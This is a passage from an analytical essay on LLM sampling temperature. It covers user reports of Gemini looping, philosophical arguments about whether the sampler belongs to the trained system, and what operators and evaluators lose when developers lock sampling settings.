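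Only one user, komin, seems to have compared temperatures directly. In *Big Problem! Gemini 3.0 pro preview thought token exceeding problem*, komin reports that Gemini 3 Pro at a low reasoning effort sometimes produced about 3,000 tokens of reasoning for a task that normally needed far fewer, at temperatures of both 1.0 and 0.0. Telling the model "Please don't think too much!" helped, at least for a time. Overlong reasoning isn't necessarily a loop. The recommended setting doesn't prevent other failures either. *Gemini 3 Flash Is Completely Unusable* describes a model that had worked since its release but suddenly began to hallucinate in February 2026, with temperature and top-p both set to 1.

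Gemini models other than Gemini 3 also repeat themselves. A Google employee reported in *Gemini repeats itself, sometimes in infinite loops* that the older Gemini 2.5 Pro would write the same sentences endlessly after reading a folder of documents. The later Gemini 3.5 Flash looped as well. According to Nokiapoweruser, a technology news site, Google found the cause in June 2026 and released a corrected version of the model without disclosing what had been wrong. If this second-hand account of a company announcement is right, the fix did not require operators to change their temperature. *Gemini 3.5 Flash (High)*, a July report by an Antigravity user, still described loops on a task that three other models completed without trouble.

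The posts make it very likely that Gemini 3 can loop at its recommended temperature. They can't show whether it loops more often at 0.0, because people post mostly when requests fail. The figures of 3–5% and 30% come from two particular workloads, so neither can be taken as the model's general looping rate.

### Better results below 1.0

Some users disagree with Google's recommendation to run Gemini 3 at temperature 1.0, which AI Studio shows in a note beside the temperature control. In *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, one user objects strongly to the note and reports that at 1.0, when asked for small code changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro also removed logs, broke logic and moved parts of the interface. The user reports far better results at 0.3.

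The complaint is plausible because an unlikely token can start an unrequested edit. It doesn't necessarily contradict Google's warning, which was mainly about difficult mathematics and reasoning. But the user gives no counts and doesn't describe trying the same requests at both settings.

Users can also be wrong about the cause. In *Gemini 3 significantly worse thant 2.5 Pro at long context*, JSON_B_Kidd reported that Gemini 3 Pro handled large files worse than its predecessor, and thought this was probably because it performed poorly at low temperatures. Many people agreed that the model had declined, but several said the decline began in early December, after one or two good weeks. One found that the model stopped reading a file after roughly 50,000 tokens, which suggests a limit on uploads. Another agreed that temperature was the cause but apparently took it to mean the heat of the device,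 and gave measurements from an overheating iPhone.

Lynchmark's *The Optimal Temperature for Gemini 3 Pro is 0.35* describes a small public test that ran 231 automated JavaScript tests at temperatures across the range. Most of the perfect scores fell between 0.0 and 0.5, though the model also scored perfectly at 1.8 but did not at 0.6. Lynchmark calls the score at 1.8 a statistical anomaly. To keep it from pulling the recommendation upwards, Lynchmark recommends 0.35, the median of the temperatures at which the model scored perfectly.

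Luck could explain a perfect score at 0.3 as well as one at 1.8. If the tests were spread evenly over the 21 temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with 11 at each, a model with a 90% chance of passing each test would get a perfect score at six or seven temperatures on average, scattered at random. The cluster at the low end is some evidence that low temperatures do no harm on tasks of this kind. It doesn't show that 0.35 is the best setting, because reliably telling a 95% success rate from a 90% one takes about 430 runs at each temperature, nearly twice as many as Lynchmark ran in total.

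## Is the sampler part of the trained system?

Moonshot AI treats temperature as a property of the model, and fails any provider that lets customers run Kimi at 0.2. The Gemini user who got better code edits at 0.3 thought of temperature as a setting for each request that left the model the same.

Both sides could accept every test score and still disagree about what "the model" includes, so more scores would not settle the question. Few people have argued for either side at length, and the unattributed arguments below are reconstructions. The reconstructions draw on the mathematics of training, the developers' rules, and philosophical work on functions and mechanisms, most of which is not about language models.

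"Sampler" can mean the procedure that picks tokens, the settings it uses, or the draw, which is the token picked on a particular occasion. Some of the arguments hold for the procedure but not for the settings.

### Rewards for sampled text

The most direct argument for counting the sampler as part of the system starts from how reinforcement learning works:

1. Training rewarded complete texts.
2. The weights cannot produce a text alone, but the weights and a sampler can.
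3. Training optimised whatever produced the rewarded texts.
4. Therefore training optimised the weights and the sampler together, and the trained system includes both.

The first two premises are facts about training. The third is ambiguous, because "optimised" can mean "scored" or "adjusted". Training scored the weights and sampler together but usually adjusted only the weights. The rewards also depended on the questions and the grading rules, but it would be odd to call DeepSeek's grading rules part of R1-Zero.

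Weights can depend on a sampling temperature without the temperature becoming part of them, much as a rifle can depend on its ammunition. To adjust a rifle's sights, a shooter fires a few rounds, moves the sights and fires again, using one type of ammunition throughout. Only the rifle and ammunition together can hit the target, and the sights end up correct for that type of ammunition. Rounds of another type may land somewhere else, but the ammunition is still not part of the rifle.

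Dang and colleagues' learned temperature is a harder case for the argument. They did use rewards to adjust the temperature along with the weights, but they discarded the temperature program after training. A component optimised jointly with the weights may therefore still not be part of the finished system.

A defender could narrow the third premise to things that act between the question and the answer. That would keep the sampler and exclude the grading rules, which act only after the answer exists. But the sampler would then qualify because of where it acts, so a sampler that played no role in training would qualify just as well.

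Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, do include sampling, for a reason unrelated to rewards. They study the characters that a language model can play, which they call simulacra. They define the "simulator" behind these characters as the base model combined with autoregressive sampling (repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text) and a suitable user interface. A base model has only been pretrained, so no rewarded rollouts could have tied its weights to a sampler.

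Shanahan and colleagues include sampling because the characters are created only when the simulator runs. This is a good reason to include the sampling procedure, but not to include any particular temperature.

### Moving a number from one place to another

Another argument for inclusion uses the fact that a developer can move a temperature into the weights:

1. If DeepSeek divided R1's last layer by 0.6, the altered network at temperature 1 would behave exactly like R1 at 0.6.
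2. In the altered network, the 0.6 is in the weights, so it is part of the trained system.
3. Moving a number without changing the output cannot change what the system consists of.
4. Therefore the 0.6 was already part of the system.

The third premise applies equally well in reverse. Suppose OpenAI multiplied the last layer of gpt-oss by 2 and recommended a temperature of 2. The output would stay the same, but a factor that had been in the weights would move to the settings. By the same reasoning, that factor was outside the weights all along. Since this works for any number, the premise implies that every such factor is both inside and outside the weights.

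There is even a third place to put the temperature. A program can sample by adding a random number $g_i$ to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total. If it calculates each one as $g = -\log(-\log u)$, where $u$ is a separate random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. Multiplying all the totals by $T$ does not change which is highest, so

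$$\arg\max_i\left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right) = \arg\max_i\left(z_i + T g_i\right)$$

The left side uses the temperature to rescale the logits, while the right side leaves the logits alone and uses the temperature to scale the noise. Suppose the logits for "so", "but" and "wait" are 2, 1 and 0, and the random numbers are −0.5, 0.2 and 2.1. At temperature 1, the totals on the right are 1.5, 1.2 and 2.1, so the program picks "wait". At temperature 0.5, they are 1.75, 1.1 and 1.05, so it picks "so". Written as on the right, the temperature looks much less like something that belongs in the weights.

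So where a programmer writes the temperature is a matter of convention, and the absence of a temperature from a file of weights doesn't show that the sampler is separate. But a dispute about whether operators should change the temperature is about the ratio of serving to training temperature, which stays the same however one writes the calculation.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would cover only temperature. No one can fold top-p or top-k into the last layer.

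### Networks that choose their own temperature

In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, a trained head calculates the temperature for each token. If everything a trained network calculates on the way to an answer is part of the trained system, then so is this temperature. This seems right, and it refutes the claim that temperature is by nature an outside control.

The argument doesn't extend to models with a constant temperature. Automatic and manual cars both have a gearbox, but in a manual the driver chooses the gear. Similarly, a model may need a sampling procedure to produce any answer even if someone else chooses the temperature.

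### The conditions of selection

Someone who doesn't count the sampler as part of the trained system can reply that a condition under which something was selected need not be part of it. Human lungs evolved to work at ordinary air pressure and work badly at the top of Everest, but air pressure is not part of a lung. A training temperature of 1 may likewise be a condition the weights are adapted to, rather than part of the trained system.

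The philosopher Ruth Millikan has developed this kind of idea most carefully, though not for language models. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defines a thing's proper function as, roughly, what earlier copies of the thing did that helps explain why this one exists. A heart's proper function is to pump blood, because pumping by earlier hearts helped spread the genes that build hearts. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, which is why we can call it defective.

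A thing performs its function only under suitable conditions, and Millikan argues that we can tell which conditions count as normal only from history. For mice, they are roughly the conditions in which the behaviour of mice actually helped mice to survive. They are not the average conditions. If someone threw every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, but a vacuum would not be normal for Amos. They are also not the best conditions, since a world without cats would suit Amos very well.

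Applied to a reasoning model, this gives a clear meaning to the idea of a normal temperature. It is the temperature at which the rollouts earned their rewards. If most operators served the model at 0.2, that would not make 0.2 normal, and neither would a test in which 0.6 scored highest. (The comparison with evolution is loose. Training adjusts one set of weights again and again, while evolution works on a population.)

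However, a normal temperature in this sense is not necessarily the best one to use. NVIDIA trained its *Scaling Up RL* model at 1.2 and tested it at 0.6, where it did far better than its starting model. Training history explains why the weights are as they are, but finding the best way to run them requires testing.

In another of Millikan's examples, an exact double of a person forms by accident out of scattered molecules. Its heart would pump, but it would have no proper function, because it has no history. Similarly, two identical files of weights could have different histories if one was trained at temperature 1 and the other was trained at 0.6 and then rescaled. They would behave identically at every setting, and inspecting them could not reveal that rollouts were rewarded at 1 in the first case and at 0.6 in the second.

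The comparison with air pressure works as a rebuttal because it shows that the weights could have been selected at a certain temperature without that temperature being part of the system. But it can't show that the temperature is outside the system, because hearts evolved in the presence of blood vessels, which are also part of the body. The two sides disagree about whether a sampler is more like the air or more like the blood vessels.

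In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan calls the line between an organism, seen as a process, and its environment arbitrary, and writes that "Every breath is a refusal of separation from the environment." She counts a beaver and its dam as aspects of one organismic system, although the dam is outside the beaver's body and can be there when the beaver is away. By that standard, a sampler that a developer writes, tests and distributes with a model's weights could belong to the same system as the weights, even if nobody trained it.

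### Spare parts and locked dials

The sampler could be part of R1 even though operators can replace it, just as tyres are part of a car. An operator can run R1's weights at temperature 0.6, at 1 or with greedy decoding, in vLLM or another program, and most people would still call it R1. If that showed the sampler wasn't part of R1, the same reasoning would show that the weights aren't part of a running vLLM system, because vLLM can switch from Kimi's weights to Qwen's and still be vLLM.

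Models with two official temperatures provide stronger evidence. Kimi K2.6's official temperature is 1.0 when it reasons and 0.6 when it doesn't. This rules out the idea that each set of weights has a single correct temperature. But each mode could still be a system with its own temperature, and the two systems could share weights as two cars can share an engine design.

A related argument is that preventing users from changing a setting doesn't make it part of the system, if what a system consists of depends on its connections. When OpenAI rejects a temperature of 0.2 for GPT-5, it restricts who can change the temperature but doesn't change what that setting is connected to. OpenAI can presumably still change the temperature itself.

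This argument seems sound, because the alternative is absurd. When thinking is off, older versions of Anthropic's interface accept a temperature for Claude Opus 4.6, but the October version rejects one. If that rejection made the temperature part of the model, Opus 4.6 would gain or lose a part depending on which version a programmer requested, even if the sampling was identical.

The lock on sampling settings is part of the served product, since a product consists partly of what customers can do with it. The lock also affects what people take a model's name to mean. Users of GPT-5 have only used its weights at one requested temperature, while users of R1 have used its weights with many sampling settings, so it makes sense that "GPT-5" would come to mean the weights and that temperature together.

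### What an agent can control

Reinforcement learning has its own convention for where an agent ends, and at first sight it excludes a fixed sampler:

1. Anything that an agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment.
2. A model served at a fixed temperature cannot change that temperature.
3. Therefore the temperature belongs to the model's environment.

Under this convention, a robot's motors and sensors usually count as part of the environment, and so does the calculation of its reward, even if a chip inside the robot performs it. Running the sampler on the same hardware as the weights therefore wouldn't make it part of the agent.

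A model cannot change its weights while it answers a question either, so the first premise, taken literally, would put the weights in the environment along with the temperature. A defender can reply that the weights are different because they determine the agent's choices. But someone who thinks the sampler helps determine those choices can say the same about the sampler.

Whether the sampler is part of the agent depends largely on what counts as an action. If an action is a token, as is usual for language models, the sampler is inside the agent, and the environment only adds the token to the text. If the action is instead the whole list of logits, the agent ends at the network's last layer, and the environment samples a token from them. The expected reward $J_T(\theta)$ is the same in both descriptions, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either.

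Researchers in reinforcement learning draw the boundary between agent and environment wherever it suits the task. For someone driving a car, the actions could be movements of the pedals, the turning force on the tyres or the contractions of the driver's muscles. The convention is meant for dividing a problem once the actions are known, not for discovering what a system is made of.

A fixed temperature also limits the model less than the second premise suggests, because the network can compensate by widening the gaps between its logits. A fixed cut-off is more restrictive. With top-p at 0.95 and only two candidate tokens, no logits could give the less likely token a final probability of 3%, because the sampler would remove it.

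Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that this kind of boundary can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. For example, once a learned head sets the temperature, the temperature becomes part of the agent instead of the environment, even though the sampler still divides the logits by it in the same way.

### Craver's test for parts

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in biology, where researchers must work out which parts of an organism contribute to a particular behaviour. Under Carl Craver's test of mutual manipulability, one of the best-known answers, a part belongs to the mechanism behind an activity if changing the part changes the activity and changing the activity changes the part.

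In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich explain the test with a roundworm that backs up when someone taps its head. An experimenter can disable a neuron and see whether the worm still backs up after a tap. The experimenter can also stimulate the neuron without a tap and see whether the worm backs up, or tap the worm and record whether the neuron fires. A neuron that gives the expected result in all three experiments is part of the mechanism.

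Critics, including Baumgartner and Casini, who summarise the theory in a 2025 paper, called the original test incoherent. They objected that nobody can change a whole activity independently of its parts, since changing the activity means changing some of them. Craver and colleagues reply that the experimenter really changes the input, here the tap. On their revised account, a part is something that lies causally between the input and the output. They add that the experiments must match, since driving a neuron with an artificial current proves little if the current is far outside the range a tap produces.

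If a language model's input is a question and its output is the finished answer, the sampling procedure easily passes the test. The model can't produce an answer without it. Forcing the sampler to pick "wait" changes the text that follows, and asking a different question changes what the sampler picks. The result is the same whether the temperature is fixed, set by the operator or learned.

The temperature itself gives mixed results:

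| How the temperature is set | Does changing the temperature change the answer? | Does changing the question change the temperature? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by the developer | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Set once by the operator for all requests | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Set by the operator's program for each type of request | Yes | Yes | Part of the operator's application |
| Learned and set for each token | Yes | Yes | Part of the served system |

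The results are "undecided" because Craver and colleagues present the test as sufficient but not necessary. Passing in both directions shows that something is a part, and in the original version of the test, failing in both was enough to show that it isn't. Passing in only one direction leaves the question open.

Their example of a part that the test misses is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. The rider can't pedal the bicycle forward without it, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and adjusting the bracket doesn't drive the bicycle forward. It is still a part, because mechanisms need stable structures as well as moving ones. A temperature fixed at 1.0 could be a part in this way.

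But the electricity supply is also steady and necessary, and few people would call it part of Kimi. The temperature affects which answer appears, while the supply normally affects only whether one appears. That makes the temperature more like the bracket than the wall socket, though the difference is one of degree.

An operator's program can pass the test without any learning. For example, a programmer could write an application that sorts incoming requests into coding and translation and uses the temperature DeepSeek recommends for each. The request would then affect the temperature, which would affect the answer. If the programmer instead reads each task and sets the temperature by hand, the request affects the temperature only through the programmer, so the temperature is part of a mechanism only if the mechanism includes the programmer.

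Even a "fixed" temperature can pass the test if the input includes more than the question. On Kimi K2.6, switching reasoning on raises the temperature. If the switch counts as part of the input, the temperature responds to the input and then influences the answer. Top-p passes only in part, because its threshold stays at 0.95 while the set of tokens it removes changes at almost every step.

The test can also miss a part when another part does the same job. Craver and colleagues point out that removing one kidney may make no visible difference, because the other takes over. The same could happen with Qwen3, for which Alibaba recommends using both top-p and top-k. At many steps either cut-off alone would exclude the bad tokens, so an experimenter who removed only one might see no effect and wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

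AutoDeco's learned temperature heads pass the test because they respond to the text and change what the sampler picks, even though the model's weights were never trained with them. Dang and colleagues trained their temperature program together with the weights, but the finished model doesn't use it. So a component's role in training doesn't determine whether it is part of the working system.

Craver and colleagues distinguish between explaining a thing by its past causes and explaining it by its components. "The weights adapted to temperature 1" is the first kind of explanation, and "the sampler is part of the system" is the second. The phrase "part of the trained system" conflates the two. Evidence that training shaped the weights around a temperature would give operators a reason to keep that temperature, but it wouldn't show that the temperature is a component.

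### Different questions, different boundaries

Craver and colleagues also insist that a mechanism is always a mechanism for doing something. The worm has mechanisms for backing up, feeding and so on, but there is no mechanism of the worm as such. Similarly, the sampler plays no role when a language model turns a given text into logits, but the model can't answer a question without it. Much of the disagreement about whether the sampler is "in the model" disappears once people specify which activity they mean.

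Whether the sampler counts as part of the system depends on whether someone is evaluating the weights or the product. A failure at one setting is weak evidence about what the weights can do, because another sampler might succeed. In La Rosa's tests, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from near-total failure at temperature 1.3 when the right cut-off was used. A careful tester of the weights will therefore try several samplers. For someone evaluating the product, the sampler is one of its components. Moonshot's customers can only get Kimi K3 at temperature 1.0, so its performance at 0.6 is irrelevant to them.

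Explaining a particular answer requires even more detail. It takes the weights, the procedure, the settings and the draw, because the same request can produce a different answer a second later. During Anthropic's faults in August 2025, the sampler sometimes discarded the token that the weights had ranked highest. Anyone who traced those answers to the weights alone would have looked for the fault in the wrong place. (Who is responsible for the answer is a separate question.)

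Suppose a programmer is using GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.2 halfway through a conversation. The weights stay the same but the policy changes, so it is not obvious whether the programmer is still talking to the same thing.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) lists the candidates for what we talk to as the model, a hardware instance of it, a virtual instance and the thread. Hardware is a poor candidate because successive messages in one conversation can go to different machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, an essay on Chalmers's view, compares the virtual entity to an Amazon shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though no single computer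 holds it.

If this account is right, the programmer is probably still talking to the same entity, because lowering the temperature leaves the earlier messages in place and the next reply continues from them. The temperature would then affect how the entity behaves but not whether it is the same entity. Congdon objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of these exchanges and leaves out what experience is like from the inside (phenomenology). On an account that gave priority to experience, a sharp change in how the replies read might matter more.

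The random draw is a bigger problem for persistence than the settings are. If the programmer asks for the last reply again, the sampler may pick different tokens, and the conversation then has two continuations from the same past. Shanahan and colleagues use this to argue that a model doesn't commit to one character. In their example, a model is supposed to think of an object and answer a player's yes-or-no questions about it. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits, so it cannot have chosen one at the start.

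Shanahan and colleagues therefore describe the possible objects, and the possible characters, as existing together in a "superposition" until sampling picks out one path. But their demonstration works only if the sampler chooses with some randomness. With greedy decoding, the model would name the same object almost every time, and the player could not tell that it hadn't chosen one in advance. The probabilities behind the reply would be the same under either sampler, so a low temperature can make a model look more committed than it is.

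Shanahan's later paper *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) traces the multiplicity of characters to the randomness of sampling. Read literally, this makes the sampler essential, since greedy decoding would leave only one character from the same weights. A more cautious reading is that the other characters are in the probabilities whether or not they are sampled, and greedy decoding never selects them. The game supports the cautious reading, because raising the temperature again would bring back the other objects without changing the weights.

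Jonathan Birch argues that several language models may help produce one character in a single conversation, and that this rules out a continuous, minded entity behind the character. If he is right, the character has no mental life that a change of temperature could interrupt. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against Birch, starting from a view of characters as person-like things that at least appear to have stable behavioural and psychological dispositions.

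If stable dispositions are what matter, the temperature can change within limits without making much difference. Lowering it from 1 to 0.2 will probably make a character more predictable but leave its manner and apparent opinions intact. No character could persist at temperature 2 in a model like Llama-3.1-8B, whose output breaks down well before that, even though the weights would be the same.

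## What operators and evaluators lose or keep

Operators who object to fixed sampler settings do so because they used temperature for particular jobs, and they seldom argue about what counts as part of the model. The fullest list of those jobs is in *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a complaint from a paying customer on Google's developer forum. The customer wants low temperatures for customer support, code and data extraction, higher ones for marketing copy, and freedom to choose the temperature for research.

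The complaint wrongly calls Gemini the only major interface without control over sampling. Its comparison table lists Claude Opus 4.8 as having "full control" and supporting prefilled answers, but Opus 4.8, which Anthropic (2026) launched in May, rejects prefilled answers and any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. The table also lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as having full control, although OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.4 and the GPT-6 family allow a temperature setting only when reasoning is off. Operators who want control over sampling will mostly find it in open-weight models or at companies that still accept these settings. One person who replied to the complaint was already moving to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, for that reason.

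### Consistent replies and exact data

The complaint recommends temperatures of 0.1 to 0.3 for customer support, so that a company can guarantee consistent replies across thousands of conversations. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, someone who works in health care also said that being able to limit variation is valuable for controlling clinical risk.

A low temperature makes replies to identical requests more alike. Suppose a single token decides which refund period a support bot gives, and the right period has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. At 0.2, the bot gets it wrong about once in 59,000 replies. But if the wrong period is more probable, lowering the temperature gives nearly every customer the wrong answer. Customers also phrase the same question in different ways. Each phrasing produces its own probabilities, and no temperature can make them match.

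A company that needs fixed wording can write its replies in advance, have the model choose one, and use an ordinary program to send it. The model may still choose the wrong reply, but the wording will be exact, which low temperature never guaranteed.

The larger loss is in testing. At a temperature of 0.2, someone who asks the refund question once will probably see the answer customers will get. At 1.0, the faulty bot passes a single test nine times out of ten, and a tester needs to ask 29 times to have a 95% chance of catching the error.

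The case for low temperature is stronger for data extraction than for customer support. The complaint calls for both a temperature of 0 and control over the format, but the newer interfaces provide only format control. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the current reference for requests to Claude, no longer lists temperature but lets an operator supply a schema that the output must follow. A schema can require a date in a certain field but can't ensure that the date is correct. Randomness can badly impair exact copying, as Phi-4's trouble with nested expressions showed, though a reasoning model has a chance to check its work.

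Even the format control isn't available to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs with either model and have to validate the output in their own code. These organisations are probably often the regulated firms that the complaint most concerns.

The complaint's case for code is weaker. Contrary to the complaint, automated testing doesn't require the model to produce the same program every time, because a team can save the program and test that copy. The complaint also gives no evidence for its claim that low temperatures save money by making outputs shorter. Low temperatures can make a reasoning model's outputs longer and more expensive, because they make endless loops more common.

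### Varied copy and fiction

People who object to fixed settings want temperatures between 0.8 and 1.2 for marketing copy. The usual fixed value, 1.0, is in the middle of that range, so copywriters lose little by not being able to go higher. They can get more variety by asking for ten different angles than by raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2, which may only change the wording of the same idea.

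The complaint also describes generating versions of an advertisement at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 and testing which performs best. An operator who only wants a good advertisement can sample three versions at 1.0 instead. Finding the best temperature takes more than one version at each setting, because the versions also differ by chance.

Fiction writers lose more. In the GPT-5 thread, one person who used GPT-4.1 for role-play and world-building said it had taken a while to find the right temperature for each project. Another decided to keep a storytelling app on GPT-4.1. These people were adjusting the output to their taste, and benchmark scores don't measure whether a temperature of 1.0 suits their stories. They also lose the repetition penalties, which act on every token over a long text. They can still instruct the model to avoid repetition, but that works only as well as the model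 follows the instruction.

Long conversations may be another problem. In *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, one user writes, without offering a test, that the model is unsuitable for long chats because longer contexts need a lower temperature and top-p. This is plausible, since unlikely tokens accumulate in the context as a conversation grows. But repeated phrases accumulate too, and a low temperature makes repetition worse.

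As a compromise, the complaint proposes that Google restore the full range of settings for verified, paying customers. Verifying customers would make sense if Google removed the settings to prevent misuse, as the complaint assumes, but it wouldn't help if Google removed them to prevent looping and bad answers.

### Why temperature 0 never guaranteed the same text

Several of these uses depend on the belief that a model at temperature 0 always gives the same output for the same input. Anthropic's older API reference recommended temperatures near 0 for analytical tasks and near 1 for creative ones, but warned that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why.

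Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

A language model's calculation normally has no step where the order of additions depends on which processor core finishes first. Many engineers blamed the order in which cores finish for differences between repeated runs, but when Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip, every result was identical to the last bit.

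The order of addition depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. In a large batch, each core has enough work to calculate whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. This changes the rounding, which shifts the logits just enough to swap two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

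The server is deterministic in that exactly the same set of requests would produce the same outputs. But an operator sends only one of those requests and can't see or control how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines measured the effect on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. It asked the model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, for 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and later near-ties split them further.

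The company then rewrote the three operations involved so that the batch size no longer affects the order of additions, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. This made serving slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines had not optimised the fix much.

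At temperature 0, short outputs were nearly repeatable, so an operator extracting a date or a one-word label would rarely have seen any variation. Long outputs varied much more, though 80 versions is still far fewer than the 1,000 that sampling at temperature 1 would almost certainly produce.

Even at temperature 1, a model would produce the same text for the same request every time if it used a fixed seed (the starting value for the sampler's random numbers) and arithmetic whose results don't depend on the batch size. A developer could lock the temperature and still offer repeatable output, though the model would run somewhat more slowly. Google Cloud accepts a seed but promises only a best effort at repeatability, and Anthropic's current reference doesn't list a seed setting. An operator who only needs the same answer to the same request can save the first answer and reuse it.

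Some operators who set Claude's temperature to 0 were actually running it at its default, near 1.0. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in the company's own software for building applications on language models. The code treated an explicit 0 as if the operator had set nothing. Operators who credited temperature 0 for steady results during that time had in fact gotten those results at the default.

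### What the substitutes cover

The main replacement offered for sampling settings is reasoning effort, which OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* calls the "remaining lever" on Claude Sonnet 5. More reasoning may lead a model to the same conclusion more often, but it doesn't make the wording the same each time or help a novelist who wants stranger sentences.

Effort levels, like temperatures, also change meaning between models. A request that doesn't set effort runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level, and it tells operators to rerun their tests when they switch models.

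Verbosity, another common setting, normally controls the length of the answer, but OpenRouter translates it into the effort setting for Claude. Neither use changes how randomly the model chooses tokens.

Google suggests written instructions as a substitute for adjusting the temperature. Instructions can specify things that a temperature can't, such as which refund policy to quote, but they only work if the model follows them, and a new model may not. Anthropic found that an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Claude Fable 5.1 from thinking first, but didn't stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above.

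The closest substitute for a low temperature is to sample several answers and take the most common one. Suppose a model labels a document correctly 80% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong label. A majority of five independent answers is right 94% of the time. If a single token decides the label, halving the temperature would give the same 94% with only one sample. Both methods lower accuracy when the wrong label is more likely than the right one. If the model is right only 40% of the time, taking the majority of five answers lowers that to 32%, and halving the temperature lowers it to 31%.

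When a model reasons before it answers, voting has an advantage over a low temperature. Voting counts only final answers, so it can combine different lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer, whereas a low temperature favours likely tokens at each step regardless of the answer they produce. But five answers cost about five times as much as one. Voting also works only when a program can tell whether two answers match, which it can do for labels, dates and numbers but not for a letter to a customer.

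### Scores and safety results

A locked sampler helps people who test models, because nobody can improve a model's score by picking a favourable temperature, and the results apply to the same distribution of answers that operators get.

This holds only while the sampler stays the same, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has. Google hasn't published the settings that Gemini 3.6 Flash uses, so if its scores fell next month, researchers couldn't rule out a change in the sampler. One poster in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, says the real top-p for OpenAI's GPT-5 models is 0.98. If that's right, a paper that reports a top-p of 1 for those models misstates its method. The complaint that undisclosed settings make research harder to reproduce is therefore well founded. A developer could fix this by publishing the values, even if users still couldn't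 change them.

With open weights, evaluators and operators can both choose any setting, but a score holds only for the settings used to produce it. La Rosa's tests showed that even applying temperature and top-p in a different order can change a score greatly. A useful report would therefore give the temperature, the cut-offs, the order in which they are applied, the serving software and the number of answers per question. The number of answers matters even at the recommended settings, because scores based on few answers are noisy.

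Refusals raise the same problem, because a model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on another. Suppose a test contains two requests that a model should refuse, and the first token determines whether it does. At temperature 1, it refuses the first 90% of the time and the second 40% of the time, for an average of 65%. At temperature 0.5, the rates are 99% and 31%, and the average is still 65%, even though the model has become safer on the first request and less safe on the second. With greedy decoding, it would always refuse the first and never the second.

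A test with one answer per request can miss such differences. If a model fails to refuse a request 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 answers to that request for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The evaluator has to do this at only one setting if the model is hosted with a locked sampler. Operators of open-weight models can choose other settings, and a developer's safety result at its recommended settings is not evidence of how the model behaves at those.

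The complaint is that safety researchers need to test a range of temperatures. On a locked model, a failure at temperature 1.8 would not affect any current user. But tests at neighbouring settings would show how much margin the default has. If the developer later changes the default, earlier results may also no longer apply.

### Without log-probabilities

OpenAI allows log-probabilities on some models when reasoning is off, but the feature hasn't always worked. A user in the OpenAI thread tested four models, and all returned the log-probability of the sampled token. But requesting two or more alternatives at each step caused a server error on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

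Without log-probabilities, evaluators have to sample repeatedly to estimate probabilities they used to read from one response. If a model gives the label "fraud" a probability of 0.9, one log-probability shows this exactly. Estimating it from sampled answers with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 requests. A token with a probability of 0.001 might appear in a list of alternatives, but evaluators need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

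Evaluators could also use log-probabilities to partly work around a locked temperature. An evaluator can take the probabilities of the most likely tokens at temperature 1 and calculate roughly what they would be at 0.2. This works for a one-token label but not for a long answer, because a different early token would lead to text that the model never wrote.

Operators used log-probabilities to decide which cases to send to a person. They can instead ask the model how confident it is, but its reply is also sampled text and may not match the underlying probabilities. Repeating the request and measuring how often the answers agree works better, though it costs more. For reasoning models, this may even work better than log-probabilities, which can be misleadingly confident.

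### Who answers for the settings

When a developer doesn't let operators change the sampling settings, it should be responsible for faults in the sampler. Nobody could reasonably have blamed an operator for the bug that made some of Anthropic's servers drop the most probable token in August 2025. The developer should also be responsible for the choice of settings, since only it can change them.

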